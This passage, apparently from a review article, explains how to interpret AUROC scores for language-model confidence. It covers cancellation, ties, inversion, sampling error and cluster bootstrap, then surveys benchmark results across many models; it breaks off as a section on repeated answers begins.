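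Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, found that the normal model fits ratings from medical imaging and perception experiments reasonably well, but warned that scores from statistical formulas may not follow it. Parodi, Verda and colleagues (2022), in *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve*, show that the link between AUROC and the share of correct classifications depends on the shape of the curve. Suppose one signal gives low confidence to 60% of the incorrect answers and the same high confidence to all other answers. A second signal gives high confidence to 60% of the correct answers and the same low confidence to all other answers. Both have an AUROC of 80%. If 70% of all answers are correct, the more confident half is 85% correct under the first signal and 92% correct under the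 second.

Acting on a score only slightly above chance can do harm. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), 210 participants saw recordings of a person telling an AI model which puzzle pieces to place, and rated how likely it was that the model had picked the intended piece. Those who saw only the model's usual message could not tell right from wrong placements (their ratings had an AUROC of 0.50), and they accepted 78% of the wrong ones. In another condition, the researchers added a precise description of the piece to each message, and an expression of doubt wherever they knew the placement was wrong. Participants then accepted only 36% of the wrong placements and still accepted 74% of the correct ones. But when the model's own uncertainty, with an AUROC of about 0.55, determined which messages expressed doubt, participants deferred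 to the doubt without making better decisions.

### Why 50% does not mean "no information"

Pairwise resolution is 50% when correct and incorrect answers have identical confidence distributions, but different distributions can also produce that score. Suppose half of the correct answers have confidence 0.9 and half have 0.1, while every incorrect answer has 0.5. A correct answer has the higher confidence in exactly half of the comparisons, so pairwise resolution is 50%. Yet any confidence other than 0.5 means the answer is correct. If accuracy is 70%, a threshold of 0.9 keeps 35% of all answers, and every one of them is correct.

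Milder versions of this artificial pattern occur in real data. Ho (2017), in *Effect of non-linearity of a predictor on the shape and magnitude*, studied blood acidity in 9,549 intensive-care patients. Patients with very low or very high pH had a higher risk of death. Raw pH predicted death with an AUROC of 0.611, and replacing each value with its squared distance from the median raised this to 0.745. In a simulated dataset where the effects of low and high values balanced almost exactly, using the squared distance from the mean raised the AUROC from 0.495 to 0.916.

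Silva-Fortes, Turkman and Sousa (2012), in *Arrow plot*, searched for such cases among 4,026 genes, comparing normal blood cells with lymphoma. For each gene, they computed AUROC and the overlap of the two distributions, which is 1 if the distributions coincide and 0 if they share no values. Twenty genes had an AUROC between 0.4 and 0.6 but an overlap below 0.5, including one with an AUROC of 0.500 and an overlap of 0.495. Some of the 20 may be chance findings, because the comparison used only 34 tissue samples and the researchers chose the cutoffs arbitrarily. The overlap is still a useful check on confidence scores, as are separate histograms of confidence for correct and incorrect answers. Murphy resolution would also detect the pattern, because it ignores the order of the confidence levels.

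Opposite orderings on two types of task can also cancel out. Suppose half of the questions are about history and half are arithmetic, with equal accuracy on both. On history questions, correct answers have confidence 0.9 and incorrect ones 0.6. On arithmetic questions, correct answers have 0.6 and incorrect ones 0.9. Four kinds of mixed pair are then equally common:

| Correct answer | Incorrect answer | Credit |
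|---|---|---|
| History, 0.9 | History, 0.6 | 1 |
| History, 0.9 | Arithmetic, 0.9 | ½ |
| Arithmetic, 0.6 | History, 0.6 | ½ |
| Arithmetic, 0.6 | Arithmetic, 0.9 | 0 |

The average credit is 50%. In this case the two overall distributions are identical, since correct and incorrect answers are each half at 0.9 and half at 0.6. No threshold or rescaling of the confidence can separate them, and Murphy resolution is also zero. But anyone who knows each question's subject can pick out every correct answer.

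In this example, the pooled score depends only on the mix of questions. If history makes up a share *a* of the questions, the score is *a*² + 2*a*(1 − *a*) × ½, which simplifies to *a*. The same model would score 70% on a test with 70% history questions and 30% on a test with 30%.

Srey and colleagues found opposite orderings on two kinds of questions in a real model, Qwen-3-4B, when they used the probability of its whole response as the confidence. The AUROC was 73.8% on general trivia questions and 33.0% on questions about little-known people and things. The average of the two, 53%, is near chance and would hide both a fairly useful ranking and a strongly inverted one.

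Srey and colleagues also prove a result that is easy to read backwards. Let *I* be the mutual information between confidence and correctness, which is zero when the two are independent, and let μ be the accuracy. Then

$$\left|\text{AUROC}-\tfrac12\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{I}{2\mu(1-\mu)}}$$

Confidence that carries very little information about correctness must score near chance. For example, at 70% accuracy, if that information, *I*, is 0.001 (using natural logarithms), the AUROC must lie between 45% and 55%. But confidence can also score near chance when it carries a lot of information about correctness. If half the correct answers are at 0.9, the other half are at 0.1, and all the incorrect ones are at 0.5, *I* is 0.61, the most it can be at this accuracy, and the AUROC is still 50%.

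A true score of 50% rules out a useful overall ranking by that signal on the pairs tested, but other pairs from the same model may give a very different result. Suppose a model answers 50 questions ten times each, with five correct and five incorrect answers to every question. Within each question, every correct answer has slightly higher confidence than every incorrect one, so pairs from the same question score 100%. But confidence varies widely from question to question for reasons unrelated to correctness, and pairs from different questions score 50%. Same-question pairs are only 2% of the total, so the pooled score is 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 51%.

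When one confidence signal scores near chance, another may still rank the same answers well. For Ministral-3-8B on science questions, Srey and colleagues report an AUROC of 49.7% for P(True), the probability the model gives to its own answer being true, and 77.1% for a measure of how spread out its token probabilities are.

### Ties, noise and inverted confidence

A score near 50% may come from confidence that hardly varies, or from confidence that varies without any relation to correctness. These need different remedies, and counting the ties helps tell them apart. If a share τ of the mixed pairs is tied, and the correct answer wins a share *r* of the others, then

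$$R = \frac{\tau}{2} + (1-\tau)\,r$$

*Euston* (2026) reports both numbers for a model trained to detect corrupted mathematical statements. The test used 200 pairs of statements, each with one corrupted member. Because the model gives verdicts instead of graded scores, it often gives both statements the same one. Before training, it gave different verdicts on 21% of the pairs and was right on 40.5% of those. Ties earn half a point, so the overall score was 0.79 × 0.5 + 0.21 × 0.405 = 48%, mostly from ties. After training, it gave different verdicts on 41% of the pairs and was right on 84.1% of those, for an overall score of 64%. The overall score alone would not show that the trained model is usually right when it gives different verdicts.

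When ties are the problem, a finer measure of the same signal may help, such as a token's probability instead of the printed word, but one isn't always available. Brom and Weigang tested a commercial model that rounds its probabilities to two decimals, and about three quarters of its answers put exactly 1.00 on one option, so no one outside the company can see how the model's confidence ranks those answers. Heavy ties do not always mean a score near chance, because they have little effect on the score if few of the tied answers are incorrect. The AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.96 across the systems they tested.

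If there are few ties and the score is still 50%, the confidence may be noise. Cancellation can also produce this result, so it is worth looking at the histograms and scoring each type of task separately before concluding that the signal is noise. If it is noise, neither more decimal places nor a new scale can help. Srey and colleagues note that a correction that uses only an uninformative score cannot make it informative, so better discrimination requires another source of information. In their experiments, combining two signals of different kinds often raised the AUROC.

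Inverted confidence, which tends to be higher on incorrect answers, is more useful than noise because reversing the order turns a score of 30% into 70%, and a score of 0% into a perfect ranking. The user first needs answers already marked correct or incorrect, because the confidence values alone don't show whether they are inverted. Using such answers, the correction network of Srey and colleagues raised Qwen-3-4B's inverted score from 33.0% to 69.1%.

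Reversing a model's confidence is risky because the direction may change on new tasks. A developer who saw only the questions about little-known people and things would reverse Qwen-3-4B's confidence, which would lower its score on the trivia questions from 73.8% to 26.2%. Under the normal model with 70% overall accuracy, keeping the half of the answers with higher reversed confidence would then give about 56% accuracy, worse than keeping a random half. The history and arithmetic example shows how a change in the mix of questions can cause this. A test with 30% history questions scores 30%, so reversing looks like a clear gain, but if users ask mostly history questions, the reversed confidence ranks most of their answers the wrong way round.

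A learned correction carries a similar risk, even when it is more flexible than a plain reversal. With Ministral-3-8B, Srey and colleagues trained the correction on science questions and applied it to the questions about little-known people and things. The average AUROC across their signals fell by 6.0 points, whereas it rose by 2.7 points when they trained on the same kind of question. Training on too few marked answers also lowered the average AUROC. On trivia questions, it fell by 7.4 points with a correction trained on eight marked answers and rose by 3.2 with one trained on the full set. A developer should therefore check each signal's direction on marked answers from the new task before reversing it.

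### How far a score can stray from 50% by luck

A measured score also varies with the particular answers in the sample. Hanley and McNeil give its standard error, the typical size of this variation. For *m* correct and *n* incorrect answers, with a true score of θ and no ties, it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta) + (m-1)(Q_1-\theta^2) + (n-1)(Q_2-\theta^2)}{mn}}$$

Here *Q*₁ is the probability that two random correct answers both have higher confidence than a random incorrect one, and *Q*₂ is the probability that one random correct answer has higher confidence than two random incorrect ones.

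If all answers come from the same distribution of confidence, θ is ½. Any of three random answers is then equally likely to be the lowest, so *Q*₁ is 1/3, and *Q*₂ is 1/3 for the same reason. Each bracket becomes 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, and the formula simplifies to

$$\text{SE}_{\text{chance}} = \sqrt{\frac{m+n+1}{12\,mn}}$$

Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a 95% margin. If the confidence is pure noise, the measured score will fall within this margin of 50% in about 95% of samples. For 1,000 answers, the margin depends heavily on how many are wrong:

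| Incorrect answers out of 1,000 | 95% margin around 50% |
|---|---|
| 10 | ±18 points |
| 50 | ±8 points |
| 100 | ±6 points |
| 300 | ±4 points |
| 500 | ±4 points |

The smaller group, whether correct or incorrect answers, limits the score's precision. A model that answers 95% of 1,000 questions correctly makes only 50 errors, so even a score of 57% is compatible with chance. Adding more correct answers would hardly help. The 950 × 50 = 47,500 mixed pairs are not independent, because each incorrect answer appears in 950 of them, and one unusual confidence value affects all 950. Treating the pairs as independent would understate the margin of error, putting it at less than half a point.

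Ties make the margin smaller, since a tied pair always earns half a point, and the margin is zero if every pair is tied.

A measured score of 50% from a small sample is weak evidence that a signal ranks at chance. Hanley and McNeil warn that a small study can easily miss a real difference. To have an 80% probability of detecting a true score of 55% at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 1,250 answers from a model that is right 70% of the time, and about 5,500 from one that is right 95% of the time. When Brom and Weigang compare methods, they treat two as equal only if the whole interval for the difference lies within a margin set in advance, not merely if it includes zero. The same rule fits here. An interval from 48% to 52% would support the claim that a signal ranks at chance, while one from 42% to 58% would leave the question open.

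The same caution applies to inversion. Armstrong's score for a pool of 18 models is 42.4%, with an interval from 39.0% to 45.6%, which is clearly below chance. For a subset of nine of those models, the score is 45.7% and the interval reaches 51.4%, so it includes chance. Researchers should also not use the same answers to choose the direction and to report the score. With 950 correct and 50 incorrect answers, random confidence values would score about 53% on average if the researcher always reported whichever direction looked better.

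The simplified formula is meant for testing whether the two distributions are identical. If they differ, it can give the wrong margin even when the true score is 50%. Suppose all 950 correct answers have confidence 0.5, and each of the 50 incorrect ones has 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability. The measured score is then the share of incorrect answers at 0.1, which varies like the share of heads in 50 coin tosses. Its standard error is 7.1 points, compared with 4.2 from the simplified formula. This is the worst possible case, because it reaches the upper limit on the standard error that Cortes and Mohri cite in *Confidence Intervals for the Area under the ROC Curve*, √(θ(1 − θ)/*m*), where *m* is the size of the smaller group. They consider intervals based on this limit too wide for most uses. They also criticize Hanley and McNeil's shortcut of estimating *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ from θ alone, because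 it assumes a particular shape for the distributions.

*Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves* (DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson, 1988) gives the standard method for calculating the interval around an actual score. The method makes no such assumption. For each correct answer, it computes the share of incorrect answers that it outranks, and for each incorrect answer, the share of correct answers that outrank it, with ties counted as half. The squared standard error is the variance of the shares for correct answers divided by *m*, plus the variance of the shares for incorrect answers divided by *n*. The six answers in the worked example from the first section scored 72% with a standard error of 25 points, so they are far too few to distinguish that score from chance.

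### When several answers share a question

All of these formulas treat the answers as independent. They aren't when a model answers each question several times, or when several models answer the same questions, because a hard question tends to produce many wrong answers, often with similar confidence. Suppose there are ten answers to each of 100 questions. In the extreme case where the ten answers to a question are always identical, the sample has only 100 independent results. With 70% accuracy, the true margin around chance is then about ±12 points, while the formula for 1,000 independent answers gives ±4.

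The usual solution is the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole questions. Each resample draws as many questions as the original set contains, at random and with replacement, and includes every answer to each question drawn. Each resample yields a score, and the middle 95% of the scores from a thousand or more resamples forms the interval. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) uses this method with 20,000 resamples of 1,750 multiple-choice questions.

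Pang, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation of the area under the ROC*, tested the method on simulated veterinary data, with six measurements from each of 100 animals. When measurements from the same animal were clearly correlated, 95% intervals from resampling single measurements contained the true AUROC only 55% to 82% of the time, while those from resampling whole animals contained it about 94% of the time. Both methods worked when the correlation was close to zero. For ordinary benchmark scores, standard errors that account for repeated answers can be more than three times as large as the usual ones, according to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), as cited by *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models.

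The interval from resampling questions shows how much the score would vary with other questions of the same kind. It does not cover a change to a different kind of question, such as the change that took Qwen-3-4B from 73.8% to 33.0%.

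## Surveys of many models on common benchmarks

A survey puts the same questions to many models, asks each for an answer and a confidence, and computes one score per model. Early surveys found that confidence ranked correct answers above incorrect ones only weakly. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2024), Xiong, Hu and colleagues asked models up to GPT-4 to state their confidence as a number. The numbers were mostly too high and often separated right from wrong answers poorly, at times with an AUROC below 0.5.

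Yang, Tsai and Yamada collected similar data in the same year from 11 models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, on ten benchmarks. In *Screen Before You Interpret*, Cacioli (2026) later computed the AUROC for each of the 110 combinations of model and benchmark. The values averaged 0.607 and ranged from 0.43 to 0.89. Qwen1.5-7B did not exceed 0.508 on any benchmark because its confidence hardly varied. Newer models have since replaced all 11 models.

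### The Metacognitive Profile Atlas

Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, ran a larger survey in March and April 2026. Thirty-three models from eight families answered up to 1,500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a benchmark covering 57 academic and professional subjects. The questions came in equal numbers from six groups of subjects, such as natural science, formal reasoning and applied professional knowledge. The prompt asked for a letter and then a confidence from 0 to 100, but not for reasoning.

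The AUROC ranged from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to 0.806 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. These are some of the results:

| Model | Scored answers | Errors | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,500 | 74 | 0.806 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 1,500 | 179 | 0.793 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1,500 | 91 | 0.771 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,500 | 127 | 0.769 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,346 | 69 | 0.765 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,500 | 157 | 0.649 |
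| GPT-5.4 nano | 1,500 | 520 | 0.582 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1,497 | 321 | 0.565 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1,499 | 917 | 0.498 |

Accuracy alone does not determine the score. GPT-5.4 made fewer errors than GPT-oss-20B, but its confidence ranked its answers much less well.

Gemma 3 1B scores at chance because it gave a confidence of exactly 100 on 96% of the questions, which left most pairs tied. With 917 errors, the interval around its score is narrow, from 0.487 to 0.508. This is good evidence that the model's stated confidence does not rank its correct MMLU answers above its incorrect ones, at least with this prompt.

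The overall scores are fairly repeatable. When Cacioli randomly split each model's questions into two halves, the scores from each half correlated at 0.87 across models. Twenty of the models also answered a second sample of 500 MMLU questions, only 71 of which were in the first sample, and their scores on the two samples correlated at 0.88.

The AUROC also varied by subject. Averaged over the 33 models, it was 0.750 on applied professional knowledge, 0.662 on natural science and 0.655 on formal reasoning. Applied knowledge ranked first in all 500 resamples of the questions, although its lead over factual recall could be due to chance. A single confidence threshold for all subjects would therefore tend to filter errors less well in science and mathematics than in law or medicine.

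The differences between subjects within a single model are much less reliable. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the widest spread, with an AUROC of 0.712 overall, 0.889 on applied knowledge and 0.485 on natural science. But the run stopped early, and the science score is based on only seven errors among 171 answers, so its narrow 95% interval (0.470 to 0.497) is not firm evidence that the ranking fails there.

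The figures for science would result if all seven errors and all but five of the 164 correct answers had the model's highest confidence. Those five would rank below every error and the other 159 would tie with the errors, for a score of (159/164) × 0.5 = 0.485. In every resample, all the errors would again have the highest confidence, so the interval would be narrow however few errors there were. Adding one error with lower confidence than every correct answer would raise the score to 0.55. Seven errors are therefore too few to show that the overall score hides a weakness in science, although an overall score can hide a weak subject.

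### Models with different errors have different pairs

Two models that answer the same questions get different ones wrong, so their AUROCs are computed over different pairs of correct and incorrect answers. Suppose a model gives 100 correct answers with a confidence of 90, ten wrong answers with 95 and ten wrong answers with 50. Its AUROC is 0.5. A newer version states the same confidence on every question but answers the ten questions at 95 correctly. The AUROC rises to 1 because all the remaining errors are at 50. If the newer version had corrected the ten questions at 50 instead, every remaining error would outrank every correct answer, and the AUROC would fall to 0.

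For this reason, Cacioli looks separately at two ways in which a newer model can improve its score. It may stop making errors that the older model made with high confidence, or it may become less confident on the errors that it still makes, which he calls better monitoring. To tell these apart, he takes the questions that the older model got wrong with a confidence of at least 70:

| Older and newer model | AUROC | Confident errors of the older model | Share corrected | Change in confidence on those still wrong |
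|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B | 0.565 to 0.771 | 321 | 83% | −2.7 |
| Opus 4.1, Opus 4.5 | 0.708 to 0.798 | 80 | 35% | −7.9 |
| Opus 4.5, Opus 4.7 | 0.798 to 0.792 | 66 | 38% | +0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, V3.2 | 0.716 to 0.734 | 160 | 38% | −2.0 |

Most of the large gain from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 comes from errors that Gemma 4 no longer makes. Gemma 4 is still overconfident when it is wrong. Its confidence averaged 91 on the 32 questions that it got wrong and Gemma 3 got right.

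Cacioli attributes the gain from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 to better monitoring, because average confidence fell from 89.1 to 81.2 on the questions both models got wrong. However, confidence fell by almost the same amount, from 85.7 to 77.9, on the questions that only Opus 4.5 got right. Opus 4.5 seems to be better at assigning lower confidence to hard questions, which raises the AUROC, but the averages do not show that its confidence separates right from wrong answers among those questions.

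Two models' scores may have few pairs in common, even on the same questions. On the questions that both Gemma models answered, Gemma 3 made 322 errors and gave 1,176 correct answers, which form 378,672 mixed pairs. Gemma 4 made 89 errors and gave 1,409 correct answers, which form 125,401. Both models got the same 57 questions wrong and the same 1,144 right, so they share 57 × 1,144 = 65,208 pairs, which is 17% of Gemma 3's pairs and 52% of Gemma 4's. Comparing the models on the shared pairs alone would remove the effect of their different errors, but it would also leave out most of Gemma 3's errors.

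The difficulty of the questions has a similar effect. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) compared seven open models on MMLU questions in English and in translations into 16 African languages, using the probability of the chosen letter as the confidence. The AUROC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages, where the models were about half as accurate. Discarding correct English answers at random until the accuracies matched left the gap unchanged. We should expect this, because random removal does not change the distribution of confidence among the correct answers.

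Grimbly ranked the English questions by how often other models had got them wrong, using results from up to 5,226 models. On the hardest tenth, the AUROC fell to 0.54. A model's score therefore depends partly on how many easy questions the benchmark contains.

When Grimbly compared the languages at equal English difficulty, 54% to 91% of the gap remained, depending on the method. But the models were still less accurate in the African languages at almost every difficulty level. The remaining gap could come from weaker confidence or from translated questions being harder for the models, and the data cannot separate the two.

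AUROC is also less reliable for very accurate models, because they make few errors to compare with their correct answers. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.919 for GPT-5, 0.873 for GPT-4.1-nano and 0.786 for GPT-4.1-mini on 108 medical questions. The reported accuracies imply only six, six and four errors respectively, so the three models, all since superseded, could easily rank differently on other questions.

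### Confidence values that the model never stated

The first version of the Atlas described GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, as a strange case because its confidence varied more than any other model's but its AUROC was only 0.530. The software that read the responses caused this result by filling in a confidence of 50 whenever it could not find one, which happened in 980 of the model's 1,500 responses. In version 2, Cacioli excludes these values, and the AUROC on the remaining 518 answers is 0.800.

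We can reconstruct the false score from the pairs. About 90% of the answers were correct whether or not the model had stated a confidence. The filled-in values therefore belonged to about 882 correct and 98 incorrect answers, and the stated ones to 464 correct and 54 incorrect answers. If all the stated values were above 50, the pairs were as follows:

| Confidence of correct answer | Confidence of incorrect answer | Pairs | Average credit |
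|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | Stated | 25,056 | 0.80 |
| Stated | Filled in | 45,472 | 1 |
| Filled in | Stated | 47,628 | 0 |
| Filled in | Filled in | 86,436 | 0.5 |

The average over all pairs is 0.53, which matches the false result. The model had stated both values in only about one pair in eight.

Because of the false score, the smaller GPT-oss-20B seemed to rank its answers far better than GPT-oss-120B. Version 1 concluded that the training method mattered more than size, a claim that version 2 withdraws. Even the corrected 0.800 needs some caution, because the 518 answers are not a random sample of the benchmark. Values were missing more often in some subjects (74% in factual recall) than in others (59% in natural science).

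In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 200 private questions to 15 models, all now superseded. If a model refused to answer or its response was unreadable, they deliberately filled in a random answer with a confidence of 25%. They argue that leaving these cases out would inflate the scores of models that refuse the hardest questions. This concern is reasonable, and *ConfidenceBench* reports only Brier scores, accuracy and ECE, not a ranking score. In a ranking score, though, each filled-in value enters many pairs, as in the case of GPT-oss-120B, so it is safer to score only the stated values and report how many were missing.

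### When nearly every answer has top confidence

*Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, also by Cacioli, tested seven models on 524 trivia questions. The models had 3 to 9 billion parameters, and all have since been superseded. On average, 92% of the responses had a confidence of 95 or more, yet the AUROCs ranged from 0.527 to 0.683. The study also tried a prompt with ten verbal categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", but this disrupted the answers themselves, and five of the seven models answered fewer than 5% of the questions correctly.

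The study's claim that these AUROC values have little practical meaning is too strong. Its reason is that a system cannot act on a signal that is identical for 97% of inputs, but that figure comes from the most extreme model and counts every confidence value from 95 to 100 as the same. A threshold of 98 could still separate some of those answers.

Confidence scores can be useful even when only a few of them are below the maximum. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 650 are correct. It states a confidence of 100 on 900 of them and 80 on the other 100, and 80 of those 100 are wrong. The lower score appears on 22.9% of the errors and 3.1% of the correct answers, so the AUROC is 0.5 + (0.229 − 0.031)/2 = 0.60, near the middle of the study's range. A team with time to review 100 answers would find 80 errors by checking those with the lower score, compared with about 35 if it picked answers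 at random.

But 270 errors remain among the 900 answers with a confidence of 100, and the confidence scores don't help find them. Those answers are 70% correct, and no confidence threshold can select a more accurate set. The objection therefore applies to a system that needs high accuracy without human review, or to a team that wants to check more than the first 100 answers, but not to a team that can check only a few.

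### A validity screen and its cut point

The saturation study classified all seven models as "Invalid" with a screen that Cacioli adapted from personality tests, which check whether a person has simply answered "true" to everything. *Screen Before You Interpret* sets out a corrected version from November 2026. The screen first divides the confidence values into high and low at a cut point. It then computes *L*, the share of incorrect answers with high confidence, and *F*, the share of correct answers with low confidence. For a signal with only these two levels,

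$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \frac{L+F}{2}$$

A model that is always highly confident has *L* = 1 and *F* = 0, and one that is never highly confident has *L* = 0 and *F* = 1. Both have an AUROC of 0.5, but the screen distinguishes them. It rejects a signal if *L* is at least 0.95 or *F* is at least 0.5, provided that an interval around the value supports the verdict. It also rejects a signal if confidence is reliably higher on incorrect answers. To pass, a signal needs statistical evidence that high confidence is more common on correct answers. Less certain cases are labeled "Indeterminate".

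Whether a model passes the screen depends heavily on the cut between high and low confidence. The screen rejects 24 of the 33 models in the Atlas when the cut is at 50, but passes 28 or 29 of them when it is between 90 and 95. The typical model stated a confidence of 90 or more on 91% of the questions, so a cut at 50 classes almost every answer as high confidence.

A rejection at 50 therefore does not mean that the confidence ranks answers badly. Only 14 of the 33 models have an AUROC below 0.70, so at least ten of the 24 rejected models have an AUROC of 0.70 or higher. Passing the screen does not guarantee a good ranking, since Gemma 3 12B passes with a cut at 95 but has an AUROC of 0.505.

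The saturation study used an earlier version of the screen with a cut at 50, so the same limit applies to its verdicts. The study calls two models' confidence constant because neither model gave a rating below 50. Truly constant confidence would give an AUROC of exactly 0.5, and both models scored higher. The study also cites evidence that the screen predicts how useful a signal will be, but Cacioli has since withdrawn that evidence. It compared the screen with a score computed from the same answers, so the two were almost bound to agree.

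A model's result can also depend on the format of the question. In another test, 20 models answered 452 two-option questions and then chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its correct answers, so it failed the test, yet its numerical confidence on MMLU had an AUROC of 0.769. Gemma 3 27B passed the keep-or-withdraw test but had an AUROC of only 0.565 on MMLU. Across the 20 models, results on the two tests were essentially uncorrelated (−0.07). The tests differed in both questions and format, so we cannot tell how much each contributed.

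These verdicts are also unstable. When Cacioli recomputed them on random halves of the keep-or-withdraw questions, only six of the 20 models received the same verdict at least 90% of the time. He chose several of the screen's rules after seeing these data and has not yet tested them on new data of this kind.

### Results for newer models

The newest models in the Atlas, such as Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, date from spring 2026 and have also been superseded. In *EarthRecord*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models, many of them current in autumn 2026. Each model worked as an agent, writing code to analyze decades of satellite images and answer questions such as whether a forest had shrunk. It attempted each question three times and stated its confidence in each answer. It could also decline by answering that the evidence was insufficient.

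The table covers 226 questions that had a definite answer. The last column covers only the 73 that ask what is on the ground or what happened there.

| Model | Accuracy in a single run | AUROC | Declined on recognition questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 89% | 0.79 | 4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 89% | 0.76 | 5% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 87% | 0.84 | 5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 84% | 0.79 | 30% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 81% | 0.78 | 39% |
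| Gemini 3 Flash | 81% | 0.67 | 0% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 81% | 0.75 | 1% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 78% | 0.85 | 43% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 69% | 0.70 | 4% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 62% | 0.70 | 32% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 40% | 0.67 | 40% |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 31% | 0.63 | 40% |

All twelve scores are above 0.5, and the four most accurate models score between 0.76 and 0.84. The AUROC covers only the runs in which a model gave an answer. GPT-6.1 Terra has the highest score, 0.85, and declined 43% of the recognition runs, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.67 and never declined one. Terra would probably have made more errors if it had answered those questions, and the confidence it would have stated is unknown. The gap between the two scores therefore reflects which questions each model answered as well as how its confidence ranks answers.

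Gemini 3 Flash seems to have a real weakness in adjusting its confidence to question difficulty. Its accuracy was 26 percentage points lower on questions that required it to map changes from the images than on those it could answer by computing directly from the data, but its average confidence was only 3 points lower. GPT-6 Sol's confidence fell by 11 points when its accuracy fell by 14.

*Decision and System One models in rheumatology* tested decision models in October 2026. A decision model receives a list of possible answers and returns a probability for each, without writing any text. The test used 172 questions from Spanish medical examinations and 52 patient descriptions, each with a list of possible diagnoses that included the right one.

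On the patient cases, Microsoft-Decision-1 was badly overconfident. It gave its chosen diagnosis an average probability of 73%, but its accuracy was 40%. Its ECE was 0.331, but its AUROC was 0.811. A threshold of 0.90 would accept 15 of its diagnoses, including four wrong ones. The ranking could help a hospital that had marked enough cases to set a better threshold. However, the AUROC is uncertain because there were 52 cases, and its interval runs from 0.679 to 0.922.

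The study computes an AUROC only when a model makes at least five errors, so GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have no score on the examination questions. Sol, a conventional language model that stated its probabilities in text, made one error on them, and Luna, which the researchers used as a decision model, made four. On the harder patient cases, Sol made 12 errors and scored 0.872, while Luna scored 0.876. Jev, another decision model, scored 0.904 on the Spanish examination questions but only 0.737 on the patient cases.

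Using more questions can provide enough incorrect answers to estimate AUROC. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) used 1,273 questions and reports an AUROC of 0.895 for GPT-6 Luna (interval 0.869 to 0.918). Six decision models scored from 0.784 to 0.901.

GPT-6 Luna had an AUROC of only 0.67 in *EarthRecord*, where it stated its confidence in text after a long analysis. The tasks differ too much to show that the way it reported its confidence caused the gap, but its AUROC on one task cannot be assumed to hold on others.

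High ECE also accompanied a useful ranking in research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, gave 100 open conjectures in geometry to ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, which newer models have since replaced. The model's average stated probability of resolving a conjecture was 62%, but it resolved only 10%. The ECE was 0.513 and the AUROC 0.714. With about ten successes, the margin around chance (0.5) is roughly ±0.19, so the ranking was probably better than chance, but the true AUROC could be well below or above 0.714.

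### Causes, and choices between answers

A survey can show that one model's confidence ranks answers better than another's, but not why, because the models differ in size, training and the questions they get wrong. In the Atlas, for example, the reasoning version of Qwen3 Next 80B has an AUROC of 0.745 and makes 104 errors, while the standard version has an AUROC of 0.637 and makes 215. Reasoning may have improved how well the model's confidence ranks its answers, or it may only have removed errors that the standard version made with high confidence.

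Prompt wording is another possible cause. Yang and colleagues tried 17 ways of asking for confidence. Cacioli found that, with a cut at 90, between 19% and 60% of model and benchmark combinations failed the screen, depending on the method. A low score in a survey with one prompt may therefore reflect the prompt as much as the model.

Cacioli suggests that scores are highest on applied questions because answers in law or medicine often depend on a specific fact, and whether the model knows that fact may leave a clear internal trace. In mathematics, by contrast, a model can reach a wrong answer through plausible steps. This remains a hypothesis, since the Atlas did not examine the models' internal states.

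These surveys also cannot show whether confidence helps choose between several answers to the same question. The Atlas has only one answer per question from each model. *EarthRecord* ran each question three times, but Opus 5.5 gave both right and wrong answers on only 13 questions. Those questions provide at most 26 of the roughly 40,000 mixed pairs behind its AUROC of 0.79, so ranking all 26 incorrectly would have barely changed the score.

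## Repeated answers by one model to the same question

In Zhou and colleagues' example from the first section, confidence is higher for the easy question than for the hard one, but it is the same for all ten responses to each question. The AUROC is therefore 0.9 over all twenty responses and 0.5 within each question. This confidence helps a user who has to answer only one of the two questions, because it leads them to the question with a 90% success rate instead of the one with 10%. If the user has to answer both, choosing a response to each by confidence gives one right answer out of two on average, the same as choosing at random.

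To test whether confidence can help choose between a model's responses, researchers sample 8 to 512 responses to each question and compare the confidence of correct responses only with that of incorrect responses to the same question. Each pair then has the same model and the same question difficulty, whereas pairs formed from different models share only the question.

### Votes weighted by confidence

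Taubenfeld and colleagues ran the design on nine open models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, with 2 to 123 billion parameters. Newer models have since replaced all nine. The roughly 17,000 questions came from GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (harder mathematics), MMLU-Pro (general knowledge and reasoning) and Big-Bench-Hard (varied reasoning tasks). Each model answered every question 30 times.

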